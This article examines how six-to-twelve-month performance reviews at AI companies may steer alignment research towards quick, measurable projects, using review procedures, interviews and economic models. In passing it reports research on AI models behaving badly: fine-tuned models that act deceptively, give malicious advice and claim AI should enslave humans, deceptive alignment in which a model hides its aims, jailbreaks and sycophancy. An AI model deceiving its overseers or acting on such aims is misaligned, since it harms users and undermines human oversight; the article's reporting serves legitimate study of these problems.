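# How short performance-review cycles shape which AI alignment research gets done

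## Alignment research and the time it takes to judge it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the leading systems, and those companies rate, pay and promote them on cycles of six to twelve months. But it can take years to find out whether a piece of alignment research works. This mismatch has led to the claim that frequent reviews draw researchers towards projects that produce results within the review period, and away from slower projects that may matter more.

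### Who does the work

The field has four kinds of employer: AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; nonprofits such as Redwood Research; university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the work has been shifting from universities to companies and nonprofits, which have more money and move faster.

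There does not seem to be a good figure for the companies' share of alignment research, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities, which gives the companies about a third. But their count includes topics outside alignment, such as bias, and leaves out nonprofits, governments and every other university. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities, so a count of papers probably understates the companies' influence.

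Headcounts have the same problem. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, with "safety" left undefined. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put the number of full-time staff working just on optimising models' outputs to improve their behaviour at more than 500, "in some sense". Whether those people do alignment research or ordinary product work is partly a judgement call.

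### Two projects and how long they took

Conceptual researchers use argument, definition and proof to work out what the problem is and what would count as a solution. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety technical research* treats conceptual and empirical work as ends of a spectrum and notes that there are generally fewer jobs at the conceptual end.

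The work reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a well-known empirical paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, began by accident. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code, and it then misbehaved on subjects that had nothing to do with code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, reports that such models may claim that AI should enslave humans, give malicious advice and act deceptively. According to Jan Betley, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the group had trained these models for an earlier project on whether a language model can describe behaviour it has learned. When someone asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than expected.

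The paper on that earlier project is dated 2025, and the paper on emergent misalignment came out in February 2025, so at most two months separate them. By June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect appears under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A reviewer looking six months after the February paper would have had a striking result and a follow-up from a leading company. The extended version of the February paper did not appear in *Nature* until January 2026, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Agenda*.

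On the conceptual side, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, wants to estimate how often an AI model will do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. The usual method is sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting, but this is impractical for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a toy example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could measure each one separately, with about three million inputs in all, and multiply the results. Real networks have much messier structure, and ARC is looking for algorithms that exploit it by working from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

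ARC introduced one method of this type in 2022, in an appendix to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The method pushes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. A clear improvement over sampling on deep networks came only in 2026, with ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The task there is to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the typical error down to ε. Each run through a network of width n takes on the order of n² steps, so the total grows as n²/ε². ARC's best algorithm reaches an error of the same order in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less when the depth stays fixed. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched sampling with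 less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though the unoptimised code often took longer to run.

Networks with random weights have not learned anything, so this result is still a long way from a safety tool. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

Six months after the 2022 paper, a reviewer would have had an algorithm in an appendix, an argument for why it might one day matter, and no test in which it beat the obvious alternative. A project that was going to fail would have looked much the same. ARC's later result does not prove that slow projects deserve patience, since nobody has counted the ones that failed. People inside a project can judge it somewhat better than outsiders can. One ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that good toy examples would be a huge win for one unsolved part of the agenda,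 and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". The same researcher expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques on another part, the question of what exactly to align a model to.

ARC is a nonprofit, and "Emergent Misalignment" also had first authors who worked outside the big AI companies, so neither case shows how a company's performance reviews would have affected the project.

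### What a reviewer can see

A review cycle is the interval after which an employer formally judges a researcher's output to decide pay, promotion, renewal or dismissal. It differs from a team's planning calendar, even where the two coincide, because a review ties one person's pay and career to their share of the work. A team can plan for more than it expects to finish. In early 2025, for example, Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of the safety team at Google DeepMind, listed six things the team hoped to accomplish by the end of the year and guessed that it would manage four or five.

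Work is legible if a reviewer outside the project can see and compare its value by the end of the review period. Legibility therefore depends on when the review happens. ARC's line of research was hardly legible in 2023, but it is much more legible now that there is a chart of error against compute.

Conceptual research can be quick to produce and still not very legible. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) sets out an argument about research priorities that, by Dai's account, had arrived on waking that same day, although the considerations behind it had already been implicitly shaping Dai's choice of problems. A manager would have had little basis for rating the work. Among the readers who replied, one called the point very important, while another wanted concrete examples and suspected navel-gazing.

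Empirical work can be slow, too. Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have tried to reverse-engineer a network completely. Each experiment may take days, but researchers need a great many of them before they can tell whether the programme has succeeded. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) contrasts that ambition with "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lighter tools to concrete safety problems to produce effects that researchers can measure at once. Of the two approaches, only the pragmatic one fits comfortably inside a year.

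AI agents can now do and test some alignment research within hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to repair in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on public benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents took six hours on average to overtake the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. A six-month review cycle leaves ample time for work like this. But the speed depended on choosing faults that benchmarks already measure, which Chen and colleagues contrasted with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what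 it knows.

A measurable target can also help conceptual work. ARC reported that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest in years, and credited most of this to a more concrete goal, beating random sampling. This is evidence that measurement doesn't always drive out conceptual research. It may matter that ARC's researchers chose the goal themselves, and that they did so about three years into the work.

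Legible work produces output that a reviewer can score, but Dai uses "legible" to describe safety problems. Dai calls a problem legible when company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would hold back an AI system while the problem looked unsolved. They may go ahead with a system despite an illegible problem, because they do not readily understand or recognise it.

The two often go together, as with benchmark scores for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They need not. Google's safety framework already addresses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding other aims, so that problem is legible to at least one company, yet ARC's attack on it produced little for an outsider to score for years. Emergent misalignment went the other way. Owain Evans, one of its discoverers, told 80,000 Hours of no theoretical model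 or conceptual argument that had predicted it, and a quick, easily scored experiment put the danger on view. Arb Research admits that its own survey of the field tries to include obscure early-stage work but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one could already write a paper about. (Dai's further argument, that solving legible problems may do harm by hastening deployment, is a separate matter from how companies rate their staff.)

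### The claim in four links

Stated in full, the claim about review cycles is a chain, and it fails if any link does:

1. Reviews score what is visible soon.
2. Researchers respond by choosing projects that will have something to show in time.
3. The mix of alignment research shifts towards such projects.
4. Something important stays undone as a result.

These links rest on different kinds of evidence. A company's own documents and its employees' accounts can establish much of what the company scores in its reviews. The strong evidence on how researchers respond comes from studies of scientists in general. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of review cycles on alignment research itself, for instance by comparing the projects of similar researchers on short and long cycles. Applying the general findings to alignment research is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how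 similar the two settings are.

The response also requires that researchers can choose what they work on. Shah writes that people on Google DeepMind's safety team generally pick their own projects, provided they can find enough collaborators and convince Shah that the project has a plausible route to impact. However, Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is accurate, a rating may not change their choice of projects much.

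Counting papers gives a rough measure of the mix of research. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, declined. They attribute the shift to commercial incentives, but the count alone can't establish the cause. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people also hesitate to put time into a project if they doubt the company will clear the results for publication. Either commercial incentives or doubts about publication could produce the pattern that the claim attributes to performance reviews.

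Whether important work stays undone depends partly on which dangers are real, and the evidence on that is mostly argument. It also depends on the whole field, because work that a company's reviews discourage may still get done at a university or at a nonprofit like ARC. Shah steers some important projects that do not suit the company towards outside collaborations or mentoring, and estimates that team members supervised about 50 external researchers over a year, who produced about 25 papers. The last link therefore holds only if nobody elsewhere takes up the neglected work, or if the work needs something that outsiders lack, such as very large amounts of computing power or access to the weights of the best models.

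## How AI companies review their researchers

Whether reviews judge researchers on early visible results depends largely on who sets the rating and how well they know the work. Large technology companies mostly follow the same sequence. The employee writes a self-assessment, colleagues give feedback, the manager proposes a rating, a group of managers compares the proposals, and the company then decides pay and promotions. AI companies don't seem to publish their review calendars, but GitLab, a software company with a public staff handbook, does. The dates in GitLab's *Talent Assessment* give some idea of how long each step takes.

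### One review from start to finish

GitLab's employees had from 12 to 23 January 2026 to write their self-assessments. Researchers have to describe their projects to people who understand them less well, and the form can make this harder. Amazon, for example, asks corporate staff to list three to five accomplishments that reflect their best work, according to *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026). An alignment researcher who has spent six months finding out that two promising approaches fail has learned something useful, but presenting that as an accomplishment takes some skill.

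Many companies then ask for feedback from peers. Colleagues on the same project can explain why a negative result was useful, or mention that the researcher's idea saved someone else's experiment. Peers are probably the reviewers most likely to recognize the value of slow work, but they do not set the rating.

The manager reads all this and proposes a provisional rating. GitLab gave managers five days to do this, 26 to 30 January, and they also nominated people for promotion that week. An alignment researcher's direct manager may well be an alignment researcher too, in which case everyone who has judged the work so far could understand it.

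Managers then meet to compare their staff and adjust ratings to a common standard, a process called calibration. In a big company this happens at several levels, each further from the work. GitLab set aside most of February for it, four times as long as managers had for their first ratings. At dbt Labs, another software company with a public handbook, calibration comes after managers have written their reviews and before employees hear the result, and the direct manager may not be in the room. A more senior leader, who may have discussed the case with the manager beforehand, then has to speak for the researcher.

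A calibration meeting might have to compare someone who halved a model's jailbreak rate with someone working on rare catastrophic failures, whose work is about as far along as ARC's was in 2023. One sentence is enough to explain the jailbreak result. For the other researcher, someone has to argue that the problem matters and that the approach might work, and they may have heard that argument second-hand. A trusted leader might persuade the meeting, but would have no result to settle the question. This account is inferred from the review procedure, and there does not seem to be any public record of a calibration meeting on alignment research to check it against.

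GitLab's managers submitted final assessments on 13 March, the company reviewed pay that month, and changes to pay and promotions took effect on 1 May. The process took nearly 16 weeks. A researcher who waited for the outcome before starting a new project would have a little over eight months until the next self-assessment, if the calendar stayed the same. A result that arrived in early February would come too late for the self-assessment and might not affect pay until the following year, unless the manager raised it during calibration.

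### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have the best-documented systems, thanks mainly to leaked memos. Meta brought in a system called Checkpoint for its 2026 performance cycle, with two reviews a year and a bonus after each. Angelo reports the shares of staff that Meta expects in each band:

| Rating | Expected share | Multiple of base bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% |
| Excellent | 70% | 115% |
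| Needs Improvement | around 7% | up to 50% |
| Not Meeting Expectations | around 3% | none |

Some top performers can receive a multiple of up to 300%. For everyone else, moving up from "Excellent" to "Outstanding" adds 85 percentage points to the multiple, and dropping to "Needs Improvement" subtracts at least 65. Because the share of employees who get each rating is roughly fixed in advance, one person's rating can also depend on how colleagues did, which may affect the risks people are willing to take.

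Meta's Checkpoint can draw on some 200 data points about an employee, including lines of code written with AI tools and the number of errors in the code, according to heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*. Such records contain little information about a researcher whose main output is an argument. Meta also tracked how many tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes, its engineers used. Some employees used large numbers of them in the hope of a better rating, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese news report on an internal memo. In the memo, from September 2026, Meta ended the practice and told managers to consider the quality of output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of the problems an engineer takes on. The speed criterion would count against a slow project, though the project's complexity and scope might count in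 its favor.

The token episode is modest evidence for the second link in the chain, that people respond to what reviews score. But it involved engineers, who could run up a token count with almost no effort. Researchers would give up much more by dropping a project for a more presentable one, so they may not respond as readily.

Until May 2022, Google reviewed staff twice a year, and only 53% of employees thought the time was well spent, according to *Google's New Performance Management Update* (Marr, 2022). It then introduced Google Reviews and Development (GRAD), which has one rating a year, two chances of promotion and regular check-ins with the manager. But one current and two former employees told The Information that some managers delivered their quarterly check-in summaries late or wrote only a sentence. If that was common, the annual rating would still have been the judgement that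 mattered.

Google's GRAD system has five ratings, from lowest to highest: "Not Enough Impact", "Moderate", "Significant", "Outstanding" and "Transformative Impact". Most people get "Significant". The rating sets a multiplier for bonus and equity, and Google gives its leaders guidance on how many people should get each rating. For 2026, it advised them to rate more people "Outstanding" and gave managers more discretionary money for high performers within "Significant". To pay for this, it slightly cut the standard multipliers for "Significant" and "Moderate", as HR Grapevine's *Google boosts comp for top performers* describes.

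"Impact" doesn't have to mean a result within the year. A manager could rate a researcher highly for work that is likely to matter in five years, if the calibration meeting accepted the forecast. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a feature already running in Gemini, Google's AI model. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind applies the company-wide system unchanged to its researchers.

Google doubled the interval between performance ratings in 2022. If that change applied to its alignment researchers, comparing the projects they started before and after it could test whether review cycles affect which research gets done. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. The results would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT came out that November and changed the industry's priorities within months.

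### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI matter more to alignment research than Meta does, but less is public about their performance reviews. The most useful documents are job advertisements for the people who run those reviews.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Performance and Talent Program Manager* describes two review cycles a year and "performance pulses", and lists calibration, the rating system and the promotion criteria among the things the new employee will revise. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Performance Programs Lead*, offered the chance to build performance systems "from the ground up". The current system is therefore probably quite new, and some of Anthropic's longer research projects may predate it.

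In both advertisements, Anthropic says that it does research as a single team on a few large efforts, treats AI as an empirical science, and values impact over "smaller and more specific puzzles". Large shared projects could reduce the pressure to finish something within six months, since a reviewer can rate one person's contribution before anyone knows whether the project will succeed. Anthropic's description also supports a rival explanation for a shortage of conceptual work. A company that regards AI as an empirical science would probably do little conceptual research even if it reviewed people every five years.

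OpenAI's review process is less clear. Sulman Choudhry, who heads engineering for ChatGPT, told Ojstersek (2026), in *Inside OpenAI*, that engineers can be promoted at any time of year and that OpenAI sometimes cancels formal reviews because managers already give feedback continually. But OpenAI's job description for *Senior Talent & Performance Program Manager* refers to a "cyclical performance evaluation process", and the one for *Senior Manager, Talent Programs* includes calibrations and career ladders that define what each level requires.

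Both accounts may be right, because Choudhry was talking about product engineers and the advertisements cover the whole company. The company may also be changing, since a third advertisement, OpenAI's *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager*, mentions moving towards "simpler, more continuous" arrangements.

Abolishing the fixed cycle would not necessarily give slow research more time. Choudhry's managers meet regularly to discuss how people are doing, and one meeting might cover the engineers who joined in the past 90 days. Under that system, a researcher whose project succeeds in March doesn't have to wait until autumn for a promotion. But a researcher with nothing to show may face questions at any time of year, and outsiders can't easily tell how much those informal judgements count.

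Even less is public about Microsoft and xAI. Yildirim (2026) recounts in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Microsoft, Adobe and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against one another by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such practices since 2022. xAI doesn't appear to have published anything on how it reviews researchers. The nearest evidence is indirect. Angelo notes that in 2022 Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, asked employees of the social network X to explain what they had accomplished every week.

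### What earns a promotion

None of these companies seems to have published its criteria for promoting research scientists. Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements show that they have criteria, but not what a researcher must do to meet them.

The companies also don't seem to have disclosed whether they judge safety teams differently from everyone else. If people who know the field calibrated safety researchers' ratings separately, much of the difficulty of explaining slow work to outsiders would disappear. If safety researchers are discussed in the same meeting as product teams, the difficulty could be worse than the GitLab example suggests, because their work would be compared with features that have millions of users.

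No current or former safety researcher appears to have explained in public what earned them a promotion. The closest testimony is about hiring. In December 2025, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that over the past year or two the safety team's needs had shifted towards people who are happy to "do the obvious thing and land it", and away from those who would rather search for the best possible solution and publish it. "Landing" something means getting it into Gemini without breaking any of the hundred or so other things the model has to do well.

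Shah did not say that the team promotes people on this basis, although a team that hires for a quality will probably reward it too. Shah's reason was that the team already has plenty of ideas and the hard part is implementing them in a complicated product, which has nothing to do with review cycles. That difficulty would favour short, concrete projects at any company that trains a large model, however often it reviewed its staff. Shah added that conceptual ability and research taste still matter, partly because someone has to test whether the safeguards work.

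Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer who worked on its coding tool Codex, called the company extremely meritocratic and described a strong bias for action, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. His account is about what OpenAI rewards in general and may not apply to safety researchers. He was not one himself, and he worked on a product whose success was easy to see, since Codex reached 630,000 engineers in under two months.

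Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a more forgiving picture on the podcast behind Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said some of the company's best researchers produce huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad, then come up with something phenomenal just as you start to wonder "is this person really worth it?" This suggests that OpenAI's research leaders can tolerate a run of failures, but also that they notice it and begin to have doubts. Chen was speaking about researchers in general, and as an executive competing for staff at the time, he had some reason to make the company sound patient.

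OpenAI may be able to find out more than outsiders can. It has advertised for a *People Research Scientist* to evaluate its personnel practices, with experience of methods that include randomised experiments. That person could, in principle, compare similar researchers on short and long review cycles, though OpenAI might not publish the results.

### Clocks that run faster than the review

A researcher can lose a project long before their next performance review. Chen said that OpenAI's research leaders rank about 300 projects every one to two months and allocate computing power accordingly. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time. Chen said the hardest decisions involve telling people that the company can't fund their project right now.

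For an experiment that needs thousands of chips, this ranking probably matters more than the researcher's rating. A researcher with a poor rating loses money but can continue the work, while the experiment can't continue without computing power. The ranking affects conceptual work less because it needs few chips, although everyone can still see from a low rank that the company doesn't value the project highly.

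Long projects can survive frequent ranking. Chen said that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploratory research than for training the models it releases, and pointed to its work on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had committed to that work more than two years earlier, when it was unpopular. If Chen's account is right, the project continued through many rounds of ranking without obvious results. But it was meant to make models more capable, which is the company's main business, so it is weak evidence that a slow alignment project would get the same protection.

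Model releases set another deadline. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and released o3 the following April. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, put the gap at six months in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Each release brings safety work. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind tests every model before launch for behaviour such as helping to write suicide notes or inciting violence, and will not launch if the results are bad enough. Someone has to run those tests when the model is ready, regardless of the review schedule.

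Companies can also reorganise or close a team at any time, which may end a project even if all its researchers had good ratings. A researcher who expects any of these interruptions has a reason to prefer work that produces results quickly, and would still have that reason if the company lengthened its review cycle to two years.

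## Why frequent review favours safe and measurable projects

Reviews can change which alignment research gets done only if researchers respond to them. Economists have studied such responses for decades using principal–agent models, in which an employer (the principal) cannot fully observe what a worker (the agent) does and so ties pay to results. Three of these models help explain why a researcher might choose a safe, measurable project over a slow one. They concern work in general, not alignment research, and none of them varies how often the employer reviews the work, so applying them to six-month cycles requires further argument.

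### Work that the employer cannot measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom use a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first, x = t₁ + ε, but does not observe the second. The employer pays αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured output. The agent dislikes risk, and also dislikes effort beyond some point, and chooses t₁ and t₂ accordingly.

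The bonus rate that works out best for the two of them together is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. Finally, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

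If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the numerator and shrinks the best bonus. The employer cannot reward the unmeasured task, so it can encourage that task only by paying less for the measured one. Suppose effort on the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as effort on the measured one (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2) and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. The numerator is then zero, and the employer should pay no bonus even if its measure is perfectly accurate.

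Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who can move hours freely between the measured and unmeasured tasks, in a job that is worthless unless the unmeasured task gets done. Any positive bonus then draws all the agent's effort into the measured task, so a fixed salary is best. This result requires people to do some work without a bonus, so the model assumes that they enjoy working up to a point. That seems reasonable for alignment researchers, who often care about the problem for its own sake.

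If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the conclusion reverses, so rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one. ARC's experience in 2025, when a measurable target seemed to speed up its theoretical work, may be an example. Whether scoring experiments crowds out conceptual work therefore depends partly on whether running them helps the same person think.

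The agent in this model chooses only once, so the model doesn't include slow projects. Time matters because it affects how much a reviewer can measure, which may be very little in the early years of a project like ARC's. A company that reviews people more often will judge more of their work at that stage, so a bonus for visible results will discourage such projects more strongly.

### Telling failure from idleness

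Even a result that everyone can see may be hard to interpret. A researcher with nothing to show may have attempted something difficult or may have done very little. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), Gross and Bergstrom build a model around this ambiguity. Each researcher chooses an effort e and a level of risk r, both between 0 and 1, and produces a result of value v, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. The scientific community sees only v and gives a reward w(v). The researcher's payoff is

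π = E[u(w(v))] − c(e)

where E means the expected value, u is how much the researcher values the reward, and c(e) is the cost of the effort.

In Gross and Bergstrom's simplest numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r. Expected output is therefore e · r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort (e = 1) and r = ½. They set c(e) = 0.1e² and u(w) = √w, which makes researchers averse to risking their livelihoods.

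Suppose the community paid everyone the same wage. Each researcher's payoff would be √w − 0.1e², where w is the wage and e is effort. This is highest when e is zero, so nobody would work. Researchers who publish must therefore be paid more than those who don't. But at the most productive level of risk, half of those working at full effort publish nothing, and they are paid the same as people who don't work. They can protect themselves by choosing safer projects. Under the rewards that researchers would collectively choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, or 19% below the maximum.

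Gross and Bergstrom prove that researchers take too little risk, but only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing and not the quality of what gets published. They found the same result in a more complex example, but have no general proof.

The model also may not fit a company. Scientists in the model set their own rewards, and they give up some output to protect one another from bad luck. An AI company is more like the "social planner" that Gross and Bergstrom use for comparison, who puts output first. In their example, the planner gets the full 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries generously and minor ones much less. Researchers are worse off under that scheme, so a company that tried it might lose them to a competitor, but nothing in the model prevents a company from using rewards to encourage more risk-taking.

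For AI companies, the model's most important assumption is that the people who set rewards can't see effort. If effort were visible to them, they could reward everyone who worked hard, and the bias towards safe projects would disappear even if they still couldn't tell how risky each project was. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute questions whether effort is so hard to uncover and suggests that better line management could track it. A researcher's direct manager at an AI company probably does know who is working hard, but the people in a calibration meeting two levels up may know only what that manager, or someone speaking for the manager, reports. Gross and Bergstrom also exclude large projects in which coordination makes effort plain to everyone, and Anthropic describes its research as a few large efforts by a single team.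 The model may therefore apply better to one person pursuing an unusual idea than to most of Anthropic's staff.

Curry also objects to treating unpublishable results as worthless, because other researchers may waste time repeating a failure they never heard about. If the risky projects would have produced useful failures, the loss from choosing safe research is larger than the model implies.

A three-year project reviewed every six months has no final result at its first five reviews, even if it is certain to succeed. A reviewer who sees only finished results can't tell it from a failed project for most of that time, so researchers may avoid slow projects even if they are not risk-averse in the usual sense.

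### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much the review interval might matter. Two researchers each have three years. One does safe projects and has an 80% chance in each half-year of a result worth 1 to the company. The other has a single slow project, with a 30% chance of a result worth 20 at the end of the three years. The slow researcher also writes interim notes, which add no value but have a 15% chance in each half-year of satisfying a reviewer. The company dismisses anyone who has two empty reviews in a row, and does not replace them or continue their work.

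If the only review comes after three years, the safe researcher's expected value is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The slow researcher's is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the company should prefer the slow project.

With half-yearly reviews, the slow researcher has to survive five of them to finish. Let s be the chance that any one review goes well, and P(n) the chance of surviving the first n. There are two ways to do it. The latest review may have gone well, after the researcher survived the n − 1 before it. Or the latest was empty but the one before went well, after the researcher survived the n − 2 before that. Hence

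P(n) = s · P(n − 1) + (1 − s) · s · P(n − 2)

with P(0) = P(1) = 1, since nobody can have two empty reviews before the second one. Putting in s = 0.8 and s = 0.15 gives:

| Reviews survived | Safe researcher | Slow researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 3.1% |

The safe researcher adds 0.8 in every half-year that they are still employed, so their expected value is 0.8 × (1 + 1 + 0.960 + 0.928 + 0.896 + 0.865), or about 4.5. The slow researcher's expected value is 0.0307 × 0.3 × 20, or about 0.18. The reviews reduce the expected value of safe work by about 6% and that of slow work by about 97%. A researcher who wanted to keep their job could see from even a rough calculation that the safe project is the better choice.

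Much of this comes from the dismissal rule, which is harsher than anything the companies have published. Changing it gives quite different answers:

| Rule | Safe project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| One review after three years | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Half-yearly; dismissal after two empty reviews in a row | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| The same, but the first year's reviews don't count | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| The same, but the first two years' reviews don't count | 4.8 | 6.0 |
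| Half-yearly; dismissal after three empty reviews in a row | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Yearly; dismissal after two empty reviews in a row | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Half-yearly; no dismissal | 4.8 | 6.0 |

A one-year grace period doesn't help the slow project much, because three reviews still count before it finishes. A two-year grace period restores the project's full value, because only one review then counts and nobody can be dismissed for a single empty review. Moving from half-yearly to yearly reviews helps the slow researcher a great deal, assuming one good half-year is enough to satisfy the reviewer, but the safe project is still the better choice.

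How strongly frequent review favours safe projects depends on how long a project takes relative to the review cycle. In Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research new study shows*, Moqi Groen-Xu, who studied Britain's national research evaluations, suggests that an evaluation every five years may not matter much in a fast-moving field such as computer science. A six-month cycle is a tenth as long, but it may still be long enough for a team that can train and test a small model in an afternoon.

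The other important number is how often interim work satisfies a reviewer. If the slow researcher's notes do so half the time, the project's value under the original half-yearly rule rises from 0.18 to 2.4. The slow project overtakes the safe one only when the notes satisfy the reviewer about 72% of the time, nearly as often as the safe researcher gets a real result. A slow researcher might reach that rate by keeping a safe project on the side, as many scientists do, but this would take time from the slow project. A manager who understood the notes might also raise the rate considerably, even if the researcher changed nothing.

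Bonuses can produce the same bias without any dismissals. If each good review earns one bonus, the safe researcher can expect 4.8 bonuses over the three years and the slow researcher 1.05 (0.75 from the first five reviews and 0.3 from the last). For the slow researcher to earn as much on average, the big result would have to earn 13.5 bonuses. Meta's highest multiple, 300%, is less than three times what it pays for an ordinary "Excellent". Promotions and shares could make up some of the difference, and a researcher with a famous result can usually find a better-paid job elsewhere.

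Treating failure more kindly might not be enough if steady work is still rewarded so much better. Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the agent can avoid a risky project by choosing one that rarely goes very well or very badly. Compared with a scheme meant only to encourage effort, the best scheme usually punishes poor results less, rewards excellent ones more and pays less for middling ones. They correct the popular wisdom by adding that failure should not be punished too harshly, "but neither should mediocrity be too comfortable". However, if encouraging risky projects makes people work less hard, the employer may have to treat the very worst results more harshly instead.

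### Frequent feedback and frequent punishment

People who try new approaches need to know how they are doing, perhaps more than anyone else does, although this section has so far treated reviews as something researchers would rather avoid. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) separates the information in a review from the review's consequences.

In Manso's model, an agent works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. The agent can use a conventional method (exploitation), which succeeds with a known probability p, or try a new method (exploration), whose chance of success is uncertain. The new method's expected success rate is q before anyone has tried it, which is lower than p, but rises to q′ after one success, which is higher than p. An agent who explores and fails in the first period goes back to the conventional method in the second.

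Exploitation gives 2p expected successes. Exploration gives

q + q·q′ + (1 − q)·p

If p is 0.5 and q′ is 0.7, this equals 0.5 + 1.2q, so exploration is better whenever q is above about 0.42. It is worth trying something that will probably do worse at first, because the agent can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't. Exploration would be worthwhile at even lower odds if there were more periods, or if colleagues could copy the discovery.

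The employer sees successes and failures but not which method the agent used, and the agent can also shirk. Ordinary performance pay works well for exploitation, where the agent uses the conventional method. To encourage exploration of a new method, the employer should pay for success in the second period and nothing for an early success on its own, because the conventional method is the most likely way to have one. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for early failure, since that is then the best evidence that the agent tried it. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (2022) contains a similar result about employees competing for promotion, in which an organisation that uses bonuses to encourage risk pays those bonuses specifically for failure on risky tasks.

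Manso then supposes that the employer can promise pay only one period at a time. If the employer rewards early success, the agent uses the conventional method. If the employer rewards early failure, the agent does nothing, because that makes failure more likely than trying the new method would. When the new method takes enough effort relative to the conventional one, no series of short contracts will produce exploration. When it takes less, short contracts can work, but the employer pays more than under a long contract. For exploitation, short contracts work as well as long ones.

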